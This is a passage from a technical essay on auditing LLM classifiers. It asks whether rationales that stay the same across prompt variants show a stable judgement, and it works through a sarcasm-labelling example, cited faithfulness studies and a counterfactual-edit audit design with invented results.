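The difference is the mutual information between the reason and the prompt variant. In the top row, "again" appears in the model's reasons only under variant B, which suggests that the wording affects them. In the bottom row, the reasons vary just as much overall, but the wording has no effect on them.

Sixteen outputs are too few to settle the matter. Even if the wording had no effect, all four mentions of "again" would fall under the same variant about 8 per cent of the time by chance. The entropy also depends on how finely the list divides the reasons. Splitting "clash" into "praise for bad news" and "cheerful tone" raises the entropy, although the rationales are the same. Entropy figures are therefore comparable only between analyses that use the same list.

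## Do consistent rationales show a stable judgement or only stable wording?

Comparing labels and rationales across prompt variants has four possible outcomes for each item.

| | Consistent rationales | Inconsistent rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Stable label | A stable judgement, or only a stable way of writing about the item or the label | Several valid reasons behind one judgement, or a label that depends on different features under different wordings |
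| Unstable label | The same feature counted towards different labels, or a borderline item | A judgement that changes with the wording, or ordinary variation between reruns |

The bottom row is easier to interpret. If an item's label changes more often between variants than between reruns of one prompt, the wording affected the label, and the judgement on that item was unstable regardless of the rationales. The rationales may still indicate what changed. Suppose the model mentions the enthusiasm about walking under both variants, but calls it ironic under A and sincere under B. If the rationales are faithful, the model used the same feature both times, but the wording changed how it interpreted that feature. The same-label filter discards this pair, so only a researcher who compares the cited features separately from the conclusions will see the pattern.

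The dispute is over whether the top row, where the label stays the same and the rationales match, shows that the model makes one judgement and reports it each time.

### The case for a common cause

Suppose five people separately write prompts for the sarcasm task. The model labels the bus post "sarcastic" every time and always gives the same reason, that the words "get to" present a forced walk as a privilege. Most readers of the post would not make this specific observation. If ten reasons were equally likely and the model picked one independently for each prompt, the chance that the other four rationales would match the first would be $(1/10)^4$, or 1 in 10,000, so something must link the five rationales.

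The simplest explanation is that "get to" affects the label and the rationale describes that effect. Otherwise, we need one explanation for the labels and another for why the same irrelevant reason keeps appearing with them. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found some evidence that labels and rationales depend on the same parts of the input, since the words that mattered most to one also mattered to the other.

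*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes a test by Ding and Koehn that counts explanations as more faithful if they stay the same under small changes to the input. But the explanations in that test are importance scores calculated for each word of the input. A written rationale can also stay the same because the model has learned how people usually justify such labels.

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, use explanations to estimate how confident a model should be in an answer. Their method samples several explanations $e_n$ for a question $q$ and asks the model how likely each is to follow from the question. That probability, $\rho_n$, becomes the explanation's weight. The confidence in answer $a$ is the weighted average of the probabilities that the model gives to $a$ after reading each explanation:

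$$\hat{p}(a \mid q) = \sum_n \frac{\rho_n}{\sum_m \rho_m}\; p(a \mid q, e_n)$$

Suppose three explanations have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and lead to the answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The confidence is the weighted average, 0.73. A plain average would be 0.60, but the explanation that makes the answer unlikely fits the question poorly, so it counts for less. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five sets of questions, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones better, on average, than the alternatives did.

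That result gives only limited support for a stable judgement, because the method never compares what the explanations say. It treats two explanations as equivalent if they lead to the same answers, and it predicts whether an answer is correct, not whether the same features decided it each time. Becker and Soatto also found that the explanations a model was most likely to write did not always support correct answers, which is why they added the weights.

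*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that "rationale consistency" separates stronger from weaker reward models, which score other models' answers. The paper apparently uses the term to mean that a model's reasons match those of human annotators, so the finding isn't evidence about whether a model's reasons agree across prompts.

One of the common-cause argument's two weak points is its assumption that the wordings are independent. Prompt variants share the task, the categories and the output format, and often most of their vocabulary. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) suggests how much such overlap matters. In one experiment, the language model LaMDA solved 17.1 per cent of a set of school maths problems when the prompt included worked examples. Taking a majority vote across 40 different orderings of the examples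 raised this only to 19.2 per cent, while a vote across 40 lines of reasoning sampled from one prompt raised it to 27.7 per cent. Voting helps when errors differ, so the model probably made many of the same errors across the reordered prompts. Agreement among 40 prompts can therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among 40 independent sources.

The other weak point is that whatever makes the rationales consistent may not determine the labels. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that a model may produce its answer and its explanation through different internal pathways, which may not even share parameters. The "get to" reason could then recur because the pathway that produces explanations is stable, even if the labels come from a different one. They call self-consistency "a necessary, but not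 sufficient test for faithfulness".

Parcalabescu and Frank apply this objection to nearly all existing tests of faithfulness, including those that edit the input, because such tests compare outputs without examining how the model computed them. The objection has less force here because the stability of a judgement is a matter of behaviour, so comparing outputs can in principle establish it. But this requires comparing the labels the model gives to changed items. Its rationales for an unchanged item are at best indirect evidence that the judgement is stable.

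### Other ways to get the same reason

A model may have a stock phrase for each label. If it writes "ironic contrast between the tone and the situation" whenever it outputs "sarcastic", its rationales for the bus post will agree under every prompt, but they will also match its rationales for posts about dentists and tax returns. The phrase depends on the label and carries almost no information about the post. A stock phrase is a poor explanation for the "get to" reason, because few sarcastic posts contain those words.

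A rationale can also be little more than a summary of the item. Two summaries of the same short post will resemble each other even if the two labels depended on different things.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) helps gauge how much agreement comes from the item. Models had to identify the author of a text and explain their choice, and the study measured how much their explanations overlapped, with 1 meaning complete overlap.

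| Comparison | Evidence cited | Factor called decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Argon, repeated judgements of a text | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Opus 5.5, repeated judgements of a text | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Argon compared with Opus 5.5 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Two different models agreed almost as well as one model agreed with itself, though the comparison is rough because the repeated judgements covered 200 texts and the comparison between models covered a different 1,000. Both models may rely on the same features. But if two separately trained systems can give similar explanations, surely one system can do so even when its labels depend on different features under different prompts. The models were also less consistent about which factor was decisive than about the evidence as a whole, and the decisive factor is what matters for whether a judgement is stable.

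A third possibility is that the model chooses the label first and then finds the best argument for it. Someone told to defend "sarcastic" would mention the clash between the bad news and the cheerful tone, whether or not the clash had persuaded anyone. If a rationale depends only on the item and the label, and not on how the label came about, then

$$p(r \mid \text{item}, y, \text{stable judgement}) = p(r \mid \text{item}, y, \text{unstable judgement})$$

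and once we know that the labels match, matching rationales add nothing. The evidence on early commitment makes this a serious possibility for classification, whichever output order the prompt uses.

Lastly, the model may have a stock explanation for such tasks that leaves out the cue it uses. *State over Tokens* (2025) lists studies in which reasoning text omitted factors that had influenced the answer, and cue tests show the same for planted hints. A model trained on human discussions of sarcasm will have seen tone and context cited thousands of times, but rarely a reason like "I called it sarcastic because it starts with 'Love how'", even if that phrase is a good predictor. The stock explanation then stays the same when the real cue changes, and it would sound just as reasonable beside a different label. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a related argument by Sarkar that a model generates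 explanations by the same process as its predictions, without access to how that process worked.

These explanations can combine. A model can choose a label, then fill in a stock phrase with details of the post. The resulting rationale would be specific, coherent and the same under every prompt.

### How much should agreement count for?

Suppose that rationales turn out highly consistent for 90 per cent of items on which the judgement is stable, and for 60 per cent of items on which it isn't. The second figure is high because of the alternatives above. Write $H$ for high consistency, $J$ for a stable judgement and $\bar{J}$ for an unstable one. Bayes' rule gives

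$$\frac{P(J \mid H)}{P(\bar{J} \mid H)} = \frac{P(H \mid J)}{P(H \mid \bar{J})} \times \frac{P(J)}{P(\bar{J})} = \frac{0.9}{0.6} \times 1 = 1.5$$

if the two kinds of judgement were equally likely at the start. Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 0.6. High consistency has moved us from 50 to 60 per cent. Low consistency does more, because it has a probability of only 0.1 under a stable judgement and 0.4 under an unstable one. It lowers the probability of a stable judgement to 0.2.

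More prompts don't necessarily help. If each additional match were independent, four would multiply the odds by $1.5^4$, or about 5, and the probability would reach 0.84. But suppose the 60 per cent are items for which the model has a stock phrase or a habitual story. The fifth rationale will then match on those items for the same reason as the second, and even an unlimited number of matches could raise the odds only to $1/0.6$, a probability of 0.63.

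A more specific reason is better evidence. The table adds an unusual reason, like the one about "get to", that appears under every prompt. Its figures are invented.

| Result | Probability if the judgement is stable | Probability if it is unstable | Probability of a stable judgement, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Low consistency | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
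| Same unusual reason every time | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| No unusual reason in common | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The common-cause argument is therefore strongest when the reasons are specific, but most published similarity scores don't distinguish specific reasons from generic ones. Even the 0.1 may be optimistic, because a model that reliably finds the cleverest argument for a chosen label would give the same unusual reason every time, whatever had decided the label.

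### Similar explanations, idle reasons

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, compared consistency with a test of whether the stated reasons matter. Six models answered 150 multiple-choice questions from American medical exams and listed the clinical concepts behind each answer. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the average cosine similarity of a model's explanations ranged from 0.66 to 0.89. When Bolla and colleagues removed each cited concept from the question and asked again, the answer changed for only 23.3 per cent of the concepts.

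Bolla and colleagues conclude that consistency is a misleading sign of faithfulness, because the more consistently a model answered a question, the less often removing a cited concept changed the answer (a rank correlation of −0.466). Much of this correlation could come from the test's design. If a model gives its usual answer to a question in seven runs out of ten, two runs will differ at least 42 per cent of the time, even when nothing is removed. If the repeated queries also used a temperature above zero, unsteady answers would make the cited concepts look influential. Bolla and colleagues describe no baseline for this test in which the unchanged question was rerun.

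Their worked example raises the same doubt. They count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept that influenced the answer, but the syndrome is the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in the paper's summary of the case. If the full question doesn't mention it either, there was nothing to remove, and the answer changed by chance. The model also switched answers on this question when the researchers only paraphrased it.

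The low figure of 23.3 per cent may also be due to redundant cues, which Bolla and colleagues acknowledge can hide a real influence. If a patient has five signs of the same disease, the answer should stay the same when one is removed, even if the model used all five.

A comparison between two of the models avoids the worst of the noise problem, because their answers were about equally consistent.

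| Model | Consistency of answers | Similarity of explanations | Cited concepts that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 13% |

The model with the more similar explanations cited concepts that had less influence on its answers. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and the paper's numbers aren't fully consistent (a later table puts DeepSeek's similarity at 0.59, still the lowest). Similarity between explanations stayed fairly flat from easy questions to hard ones, while the influence of the cited concepts rose. If similarity tracked what decided the answers, one would expect the two to move together more closely.

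Reviews generally treat consistency and faithfulness as separate properties. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts metrics from 362 papers on explainable AI and lists consistency (the same explanation on repeated evaluation) separately from fidelity (its term for faithfulness). *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) likewise treats consistency, plausibility and faithfulness as different dimensions. The separation makes sense because a program that printed "the tone is ironic" for every item would be perfectly consistent, even if tone had nothing to do with how it chose its labels.

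### Different reasons for the same label

With the figures above, differing reasons are strong evidence against a stable judgement, but those figures assume that a stable judgement nearly always produces similar rationales. There are often several good reasons for a label, and a short rationale has room for only one, so a stable judgement can produce different rationales.

Self-consistency decoding, which Wang and colleagues introduced, relies on different lines of reasoning reaching the same answer. The model samples many solutions to one question, and the method returns the most common final answer. One question was how far apart two stops were on a 60-mile bike trip, with the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. One sampled solution subtracted both distances from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. The steps differ, but both solutions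 are valid and give 25 miles. The greedy output, which the method is meant to improve on, left out the last 15 miles and gave 40.

With 40 samples, PaLM's accuracy on these school maths problems rose from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. The share of samples that agreed on an answer also correlated strongly with accuracy. Agreement is more convincing here when the reasoning varies, because different lines of reasoning are unlikely to produce the same wrong number.

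Classification offers less of this protection because a two-label task has only one wrong answer, where a maths problem has countless, so any two mistaken outputs will agree. Voting still helped on e-SNLI, a natural language inference task with three labels. PaLM scored 85.8 per cent without reasoning, 81.0 with a single chain of reasoning and 88.4 with the vote. But a label may win the vote because most of the samples share a bias.

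Agreement between answers also doesn't show that the reasoning produced them. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested four more recent models on 100 of the same kind of maths problem. A line of reasoning counted as faithful if the model gave a different answer when it had to reply without reasoning. With five samples instead of one, the score fell from 0.540 to 0.510 for GPT-5.2 and rose from 0.270 to 0.891 for Claude Opus 4.5. Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model. But the increase for Claude is hard to believe. Every sample comes from the same prompt at the same temperature, so if the score is the share of samples that pass, as the paper defines it, more samples should make the score more precise without changing it much. Something else in the measurement may have changed.

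People give different reasons for the same label too. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues asked five annotators to judge whether a sentence followed from a caption, contradicted it or did neither, and to explain their choice. The annotators later judged the same sentence against the photograph the caption described. The pattern of disagreement between annotators changed for 170 of the 225 sentences, and the researchers classified all 850 pairs of explanations for those 170.

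| Label | Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | 414 |
| Same | Similar | 234 |
| Same | Changed | 157 |
| Remaining pairs, including unclear ones | | 45 |

The reason differed in 40 per cent of the 391 pairs in which the annotator kept the label and the researchers could compare the reasons. A stable label therefore seems to be weak evidence that the reason behind it is stable, in people as in models. A second coder agreed on 89.1 per cent of a sample of 101 pairs (kappa 0.74), so the coding was fairly reliable.

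The 40 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to prompt variants. The evidence changed from a caption to a photograph, and an annotator who sees something new in the photograph ought to mention it. In many of these cases different features probably decided the label, which counts here as a change of judgement, and a justified one. Riedler and colleagues also analysed only sentences for which disagreement had shifted, where changed reasons are likely to be more common. A closer comparison would be to ask the same people about the same caption twice, with the question worded differently.

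Dembinsky and colleagues say we should not expect two models with the same predictions to have the same explanations, because one outcome can have several valid reasons (the *Rashomon effect*). The effect also makes inconsistency in a single model harder to interpret, since a model with a stable judgement can often choose among several good reasons. Suppose stable judgements produce consistent rationales 70 per cent of the time and unstable ones 60 per cent. Starting from even odds, high consistency raises the probability of a stable judgement to only 0.54, and low consistency lowers it to only 0.43.

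Inconsistent reasons are stronger evidence of an unstable judgement when they vary with the prompt's wording. If the reasons vary just as much when the same prompt is rerun, the model may be picking between reasons that both support the label. If they change only when the prompt is reworded, the basis for the label may have changed too.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can train a model to give the same label under every prompt. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, do this with a method called F²C that needs no correct labels. The model labels each item under $V$ prompt variants. If more than half the labels match, the majority label $c^*$ becomes the target for all of them, and training reduces the average

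$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} -\log p(c^* \mid x_v)$$

where $x_v$ is the item under variant $v$. Items without a majority contribute nothing. A second component pulls the hesitant and dissenting variants towards the ones that choose the majority label with confidence.

Across 11 datasets with 4 to 15 variants each, agreement rose by 11.62 per cent on average and F1, a measure of accuracy, by 8.94 per cent. Agreement also improved on prompt formats not used in training. So the method does more than make a model consistent on familiar prompts, and someone who needs reliable labels might reasonably prefer the trained model.

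Agreement across prompts is nevertheless weaker evidence of a stable judgement after F²C training. Suppose the model labels a sincere post "sarcastic" under four of six prompt variants because the post begins "Love how", and labels it correctly under the other two. F²C will train the model to give the wrong label under those two as well, which removes the disagreement that had been a warning. To put numbers on this, suppose half of all items have a stable judgement, and that before training the labels match under every variant for 90 per cent of those items and 60 per cent of the rest. A full set of matching labels then raises the probability of a stable judgement from 0.50 to 0.60. If training raises the two rates to 98 and 90 per cent, matching labels raise the probability only to 0.52. Training may also make more judgements stable, which would raise the starting point of 0.50, but we can't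 tell from the agreement whether it has.

F²C acts only on the words of the label, so it doesn't directly make rationales more alike. It can still affect a comparison of rationales, because pairs that the same-label filter used to discard now pass. If the model fits its rationales to its labels, the rationales in those pairs will match too. Other methods also train on the reasoning. According to Hejabi and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on all the lines of reasoning that led to the majority answer.

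Training a rationale to meet a consistency target doesn't make it true. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) had models insert checkable claims into their reasoning. They also trained an added component to predict from a model's internal state whether a program would confirm those claims. On a coding task, the claims and the checks matched 98.6 per cent of the time, but the explanations around the claims, though fluent, described unrelated algorithms.

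Dembinsky and colleagues connect this kind of problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. An outside auditor usually doesn't know whether a developer has trained a model to agree with itself across prompts. High agreement could therefore reflect a steadier judgement or training for agreement, and the rationales will read the same in both cases.

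## How can an audit tell a stable judgement from stable wording?

An audit can tell a stable judgement from stable wording only if it edits the posts as well as rewording the prompt, and makes the same edits under every prompt variant. If the judgement is stable, an edit that flips the label under one variant should flip it under the others, however the model words its rationales.

The example below applies this design to two classifiers, M and N. Both the classifiers and their results are invented. Each classifier labels 200 posts as sarcastic or non-sarcastic, three times under each of four prompt variants, A to D. That makes $200 \times 4 \times 3 = 2{,}400$ outputs per classifier before any editing.

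### Choosing the posts

Labels rarely change on clear-cut posts, even when an edit affects the model. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probability that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the label. Half of the 200 posts are therefore borderline, meaning that human annotators disagreed on them. Choosing posts on which M or N had already changed its label would instead be circular.

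Borderline posts are then over-represented, so the results must be weighted to describe ordinary posts. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a guide for economists who use AI to turn texts and images into data, recommend sampling difficult cases more heavily, with a known probability of selection for each case. Suppose we draw 100 clear posts from a pool of 9,000 and 100 borderline posts from a pool of 1,000. If labels change for 2 per cent of the clear posts and 20 per cent of the borderline ones, the share that change is 11 per cent in the sample but $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3.8$ per cent in the two pools combined. The tables below describe the sample.

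### Four versions of each post

| Version | Text for the bus post | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Bus 14 cancelled again. Love how much walking I get to do now. | – |
| Cited feature removed | Bus 14 is back. Love how little walking I have to do now. | The clash goes, "Love how" stays |
| Irrelevant edit | Tram 9 scrapped again. Love how much walking I get to do today. | Four words change, as in the version above, but the clash stays |
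| Uncited cue | Posted in: Happy Walkers. Bus 14 cancelled again. Love how much walking I get to do now. | A forum name points towards the other label |

For posts that the classifier labels non-sarcastic, the second version removes whatever the rationale cites as a sign of sincerity and changes the forum's name to one such as "Daily Grumbles".

The auditor has to use the same edited text under all four variants, because if each variant's rationale got its own edit, different responses could reflect different edits. The 12 rationales for a post may cite several features, so the auditor removes the one they cite most often, and writes a second edit if another feature is cited almost as often.

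Both kinds of targeted edit have precedents. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) removes the words that a model lists as important and checks whether its prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) inserts a word and, if the label changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions it. An unchanged label gives no information about faithfulness in that test, but it can be informative in the crossed design, where a label that stays the same under A and changes under C is evidence that the judgement differs.

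An irrelevant edit shows how much the label moves when the text changes at all. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 per cent of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1 per cent when they paraphrased a single sentence, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of bias. Comparing with reruns would not have been enough. When they re-examined a study of medical triage, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The length of the control edit also matters. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent as the share of the text altered by the paraphrase rose from 5 to 60 per cent.

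The control also has to run under every variant. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* removed objects from 500 images and compared the effect on one model's labels under two output orders. The label changed in 9.4 per cent of cases when it came first and 13.8 per cent when the reasoning came first. Sending the images through the same editor without removing anything changed 3.6 and 8.0 per cent of labels, respectively. The difference is 5.8 points for both orders, so the higher rate with the reasoning first does not show that the model is more sensitive to the objects in that order.

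With the three edited versions, each classifier produces $4 \times 2{,}400 = 9{,}600$ outputs.

### Before the edits, the classifiers look the same

Each post has 12 original outputs, which form 12 pairs from reruns of the same variant and 54 pairs from different variants. Over all posts, there are 2,400 same-variant pairs and 10,800 different-variant pairs.

| Pairs with different labels | M | N |
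|---|---|---|
| Reruns of the same variant | 144 of 2,400 (6.0%) | 144 of 2,400 (6.0%) |
| Different variants | 972 of 10,800 (9.0%) | 1,026 of 10,800 (9.5%) |
| Difference, due to wording | 3.0 points | 3.5 points |

Both classifiers have fairly stable labels, and the audit would publish Krippendorff's alpha beside these figures in case one label dominates.

The auditor computes the normalised score $C$ for the rationales with and without the same-label filter. Suppose the different-post floor is 0.70 and the opposite-label floor is 0.78.

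| | M, same label | M, all pairs | N, same label | N, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between reruns | 0.890 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.893 |
| Similarity between variants | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.843 |
| $C$ with the different-post floor | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| $C$ with the opposite-label floor | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

For M with the same-label filter and the lower floor, for example,

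$$C = \frac{0.84 - 0.70}{0.89 - 0.70} = 0.74$$

Without the filter, the average includes the 9 per cent of pairs with different labels, whose similarity is 0.78, so M's similarity between variants becomes $0.91 \times 0.84 + 0.09 \times 0.78 = 0.835$. The filter makes little difference here because most labels match.

N's rationales are slightly more consistent than M's on every line. An auditor who looked only at these results would rate the two classifiers as equals or prefer N.

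### After the edits, they separate

For each post, version and variant, the auditor takes the majority label across the three runs. An edit counts as changing the label if the majority label for the edited post differs from that for the original under the same variant. The table shows the percentage of the 200 posts whose label changed.

| Edit | Classifier | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
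| Cited feature removed | M | 47 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| | N | 70 | 68 | 24 | 22 | 46 |
| Irrelevant edit | M | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| | N | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Uncited cue | M | 24 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| | N | 8 | 8 | 40 | 40 | 24 |

Averaged over the four variants, removing the cited feature changes the label 39.5 percentage points more often than the irrelevant edit does, for both classifiers. A faithfulness test that pooled the variants would therefore find no difference between M and N, but testing each variant separately shows one. For M, the excess is between 38 and 41 points under every variant. For N, it is 63 points under A and 62 under B, but only 17 under C and 16 under D, where the forum name has five times as much effect as under A and B.

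Similar rates across the columns don't prove that M is stable, because the edit could be flipping different posts under each variant. The next table shows, for each post, the number of variants under which its label changed.

| Edit | Classifier | None | One | Two | Three | All four | Same response under all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited feature removed | M | 98 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 80 | 178 (89%) |
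| | N | 52 | 10 | 92 | 10 | 36 | 88 (44%) |
| Irrelevant edit | M | 176 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 181 (90.5%) |
| | N | 174 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 178 (89%) |
| Uncited cue | M | 142 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 40 | 182 (91%) |
| | N | 110 | 12 | 64 | 4 | 10 | 120 (60%) |

The last column is the number of posts that changed under none of the variants or under all four. For M and the removed feature, that is $98 + 80 = 178$. If each variant had flipped its 45 to 47 per cent of posts independently of the others, this total would be only about 26. Of the 92 posts where N's label changed under exactly two variants, 90 changed under A and B.

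A high figure in the last column is weak evidence of a stable judgement unless the edits also change the label. A classifier that calls every post sarcastic, as InternVL2-8B did in the sarcasm study, would score 100 per cent. M's 89 per cent is evidence of a stable judgement because the edit changed many more labels than the control did.

Some of the remaining differences between variants are ordinary variation between runs. To measure it, the auditor pairs the first run on the original post with the first run on the edited post, the second with the second and the third with the third. Each variant then has three separate responses per post, "changed" or "unchanged". As with labels, the auditor subtracts the disagreement between reruns from the disagreement between variants, and the remainder is the excess. For the removed feature, the results are:

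| | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that differ between reruns | 240 of 2,400 (10.0%) | 240 of 2,400 (10.0%) |
| Responses that differ between variants | 1,296 of 10,800 (12.0%) | 4,104 of 10,800 (38.0%) |
| Excess | 2.0 points | 28.0 points |

Model N labels posts by the clash under prompts A and B but relies more on the forum under C and D, even though its rationales always cite the clash. The weight that model M gives to each factor barely changes across the four prompts, so its judgement is stable as far as these edits can show.

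Adding the forum name changed M's majority label in 192 of the 800 combinations of post and variant. If the new rationale mentions the forum in only 24 of those 192 (12.5 per cent), M's judgement is stable, but its rationales still consistently leave out part of the basis for that judgement.

### When only the threshold moves

A reworded prompt may make a model readier to answer "sarcastic" without changing which features it uses. Suppose that $p_v$ is the probability of "sarcastic" under variant $v$, and that its log-odds are a sum of contributions from the post's features:

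$$\log\frac{p_v}{1 - p_v} = b_v + \sum_j w_{vj}\, x_j$$

The weight $w_{vj}$ measures how much feature $j$ counts, and $b_v$ is the model's general leaning towards "sarcastic". Suppose the log-odds for a post are 1.0 under A and 2.0 under B, and removing the clash lowers both by 1.5, to −0.5 and 0.5. The label changes under A but not under B, although the clash counted equally in both.

A different leaning can't easily explain N's results. A stronger leaning towards "sarcastic" would make both the removal and the forum name less effective on posts labelled sarcastic and more effective on the rest, rather than weakening one edit and strengthening the other. A simple further check is to compare the share of "sarcastic" labels under each variant.

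If the model's label probabilities are available, the auditor can compare changes in log-odds directly, and a constant shift in $b_v$ cancels out. Probabilities also reveal effects too small to flip a label. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on probabilities detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. Without these probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, the auditor needs more runs per variant.

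### Counting posts instead of outputs

The 10,800 pairs of outputs come from only 200 posts, and outputs for the same post tend to resemble each other. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the standard correction for data of this kind, the *design effect*:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(B - 1)$$

$B$ is the number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. With 12 outputs per post and a hypothetical $\rho$ of 0.8, the design effect is $1 + 0.8 \times 11 = 9.8$. The 2,400 outputs then carry about as much information as $2{,}400 / 9.8 = 245$ independent ones. More reruns would help measure the rerun baseline but would be a poor substitute for more posts.

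The practical way to calculate an interval for each statistic is to resample posts. The auditor draws 200 posts at random with replacement, 100 from the clear group and 100 from the borderline group to keep the design's balance. The auditor keeps every output for each post drawn, so that each comparison between an edit and its control uses the same posts, and then recalculates all the statistics. After perhaps 10,000 repeats, the middle 95 per cent of the results for each statistic gives its interval.

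*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups for the same reason, since treating repeated answers to a question as independent understates the error. The size of the understatement varies with the data. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling 200 groups of six comparisons widened the intervals by 11 to 27 per cent compared with resampling individual comparisons.

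In the example, label disagreement between variants was 9.0 per cent for M and 9.5 per cent for N. Treating the 10,800 pairs as independent gives M's figure a margin of about 0.5 points. If all the pairs from a post carried no more information than a single pair, the margin would be 4.0 points. The true margin is between these two figures, and the difference between M and N is probably noise.

The gap between M and N in responses to the removed feature is far too large to be sampling error. Each post contributes one observation to the final column of the response table, so a Wilson interval for a proportion gives a fair approximation. The interval runs from 84 to 93 per cent for M and from 37 to 51 per cent for N.

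Resampling the four variants along with the posts would add little. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tried this with three or four sentence templates and also reported intervals based on items, because so few templates are a weak basis for an interval. It is better to treat the variants as fixed and limit the conclusion to them, since M could still fail under a fifth wording. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit with several prompt variants, notes that its intervals don't cover other families of prompts.

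### Checking the scores against people

Before relying on $C$, the auditor should have two people read a sample of the rationale pairs without knowing the classifier, the variant or the similarity score. For each pair, they decide whether both rationales cite the same feature and count it towards the same label. If the pairs they match score no higher than the pairs they reject, $C$ is measuring something other than reasons.

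The readers can also correct a judge model that has compared all the pairs. Dell and Rambachan describe an estimator that adds the judge's average error in a random sample to its overall result:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{m}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \left(m_i - \hat{m}_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{m}_i$ is 1 if the judge marks pair $i$ as giving the same reason, and $m_i$ is 1 if the readers do. Suppose the judge marks 82 per cent of all pairs as matching. In a sample of 150 pairs, one from each of 150 randomly chosen posts, the judge marks 120 (80 per cent) as matching and the readers mark 102 (68 per cent). The corrected estimate is $82 + (68 - 80) = 70$ per cent. This estimate is valid even if the judge is badly biased, though a poor judge makes it less precise. By Anglin's figures, estimating a share near 70 per cent to within 7.5 points takes about 140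 independent observations.

A second judge model is a poor replacement for the readers. Dell and Rambachan point out that models have similar architectures and training data and tend to make mistakes on the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Fixing the choices in advance

Three possible encoders, two floors and an optional same-label filter already give 12 versions of $C$. An auditor could make either classifier look good by computing them all and publishing the most favourable one. Dell and Rambachan describe such searching as p-hacking through the choice of measurement. They cite a replication of annotation tasks from 21 published studies. In that replication, a handful of prompt paraphrases could make almost any hypothesis appear statistically significant.

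The auditor should therefore fix the variants, encoder, floors, edits and main statistic (here, the excess disagreement in responses) before seeing the results. Comparing A and B with C and D makes N easier to understand, but this grouping came from the results, so testing it would require new posts.

The plan must also define what counts as an effect. Karvonen and colleagues treat an edit as effective if it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if the change is at most 15, and they exclude the cases in between. With three runs, the majority label can change when only one run does, a shift of just 33 points. More runs would allow a stricter rule.

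### What the edits can miss

Edits often change more than the auditor intends. Changing the post to "Bus 14 is back" removes the clash, but also removes the word "again" and turns bad news into good. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* reports a manual check of 141 image edits, in which 87.9 per cent were correct and correctly described. This audit should include a similar check, in which readers confirm that the cited feature is gone and the rest of the post still makes sense.

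Because every variant receives the same edited text, a failed edit doesn't in itself favour one variant. But it can hide a difference between variants if the label doesn't change under any of them. An edit with a side effect can also create a difference if the side effect changes the label under only some variants. As a general remedy, Yang and colleagues mention expressing the same change in several ways and checking whether the effect persists. For a subset of posts, the auditor could write a second edit that removes the clash by making the second sentence gloomy and leaving the bus cancelled.

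Control edits are imperfect too. A paraphrase can subtly change the meaning, which inflates the baseline. A targeted edit may therefore have a real effect even if that effect is no larger than the baseline.

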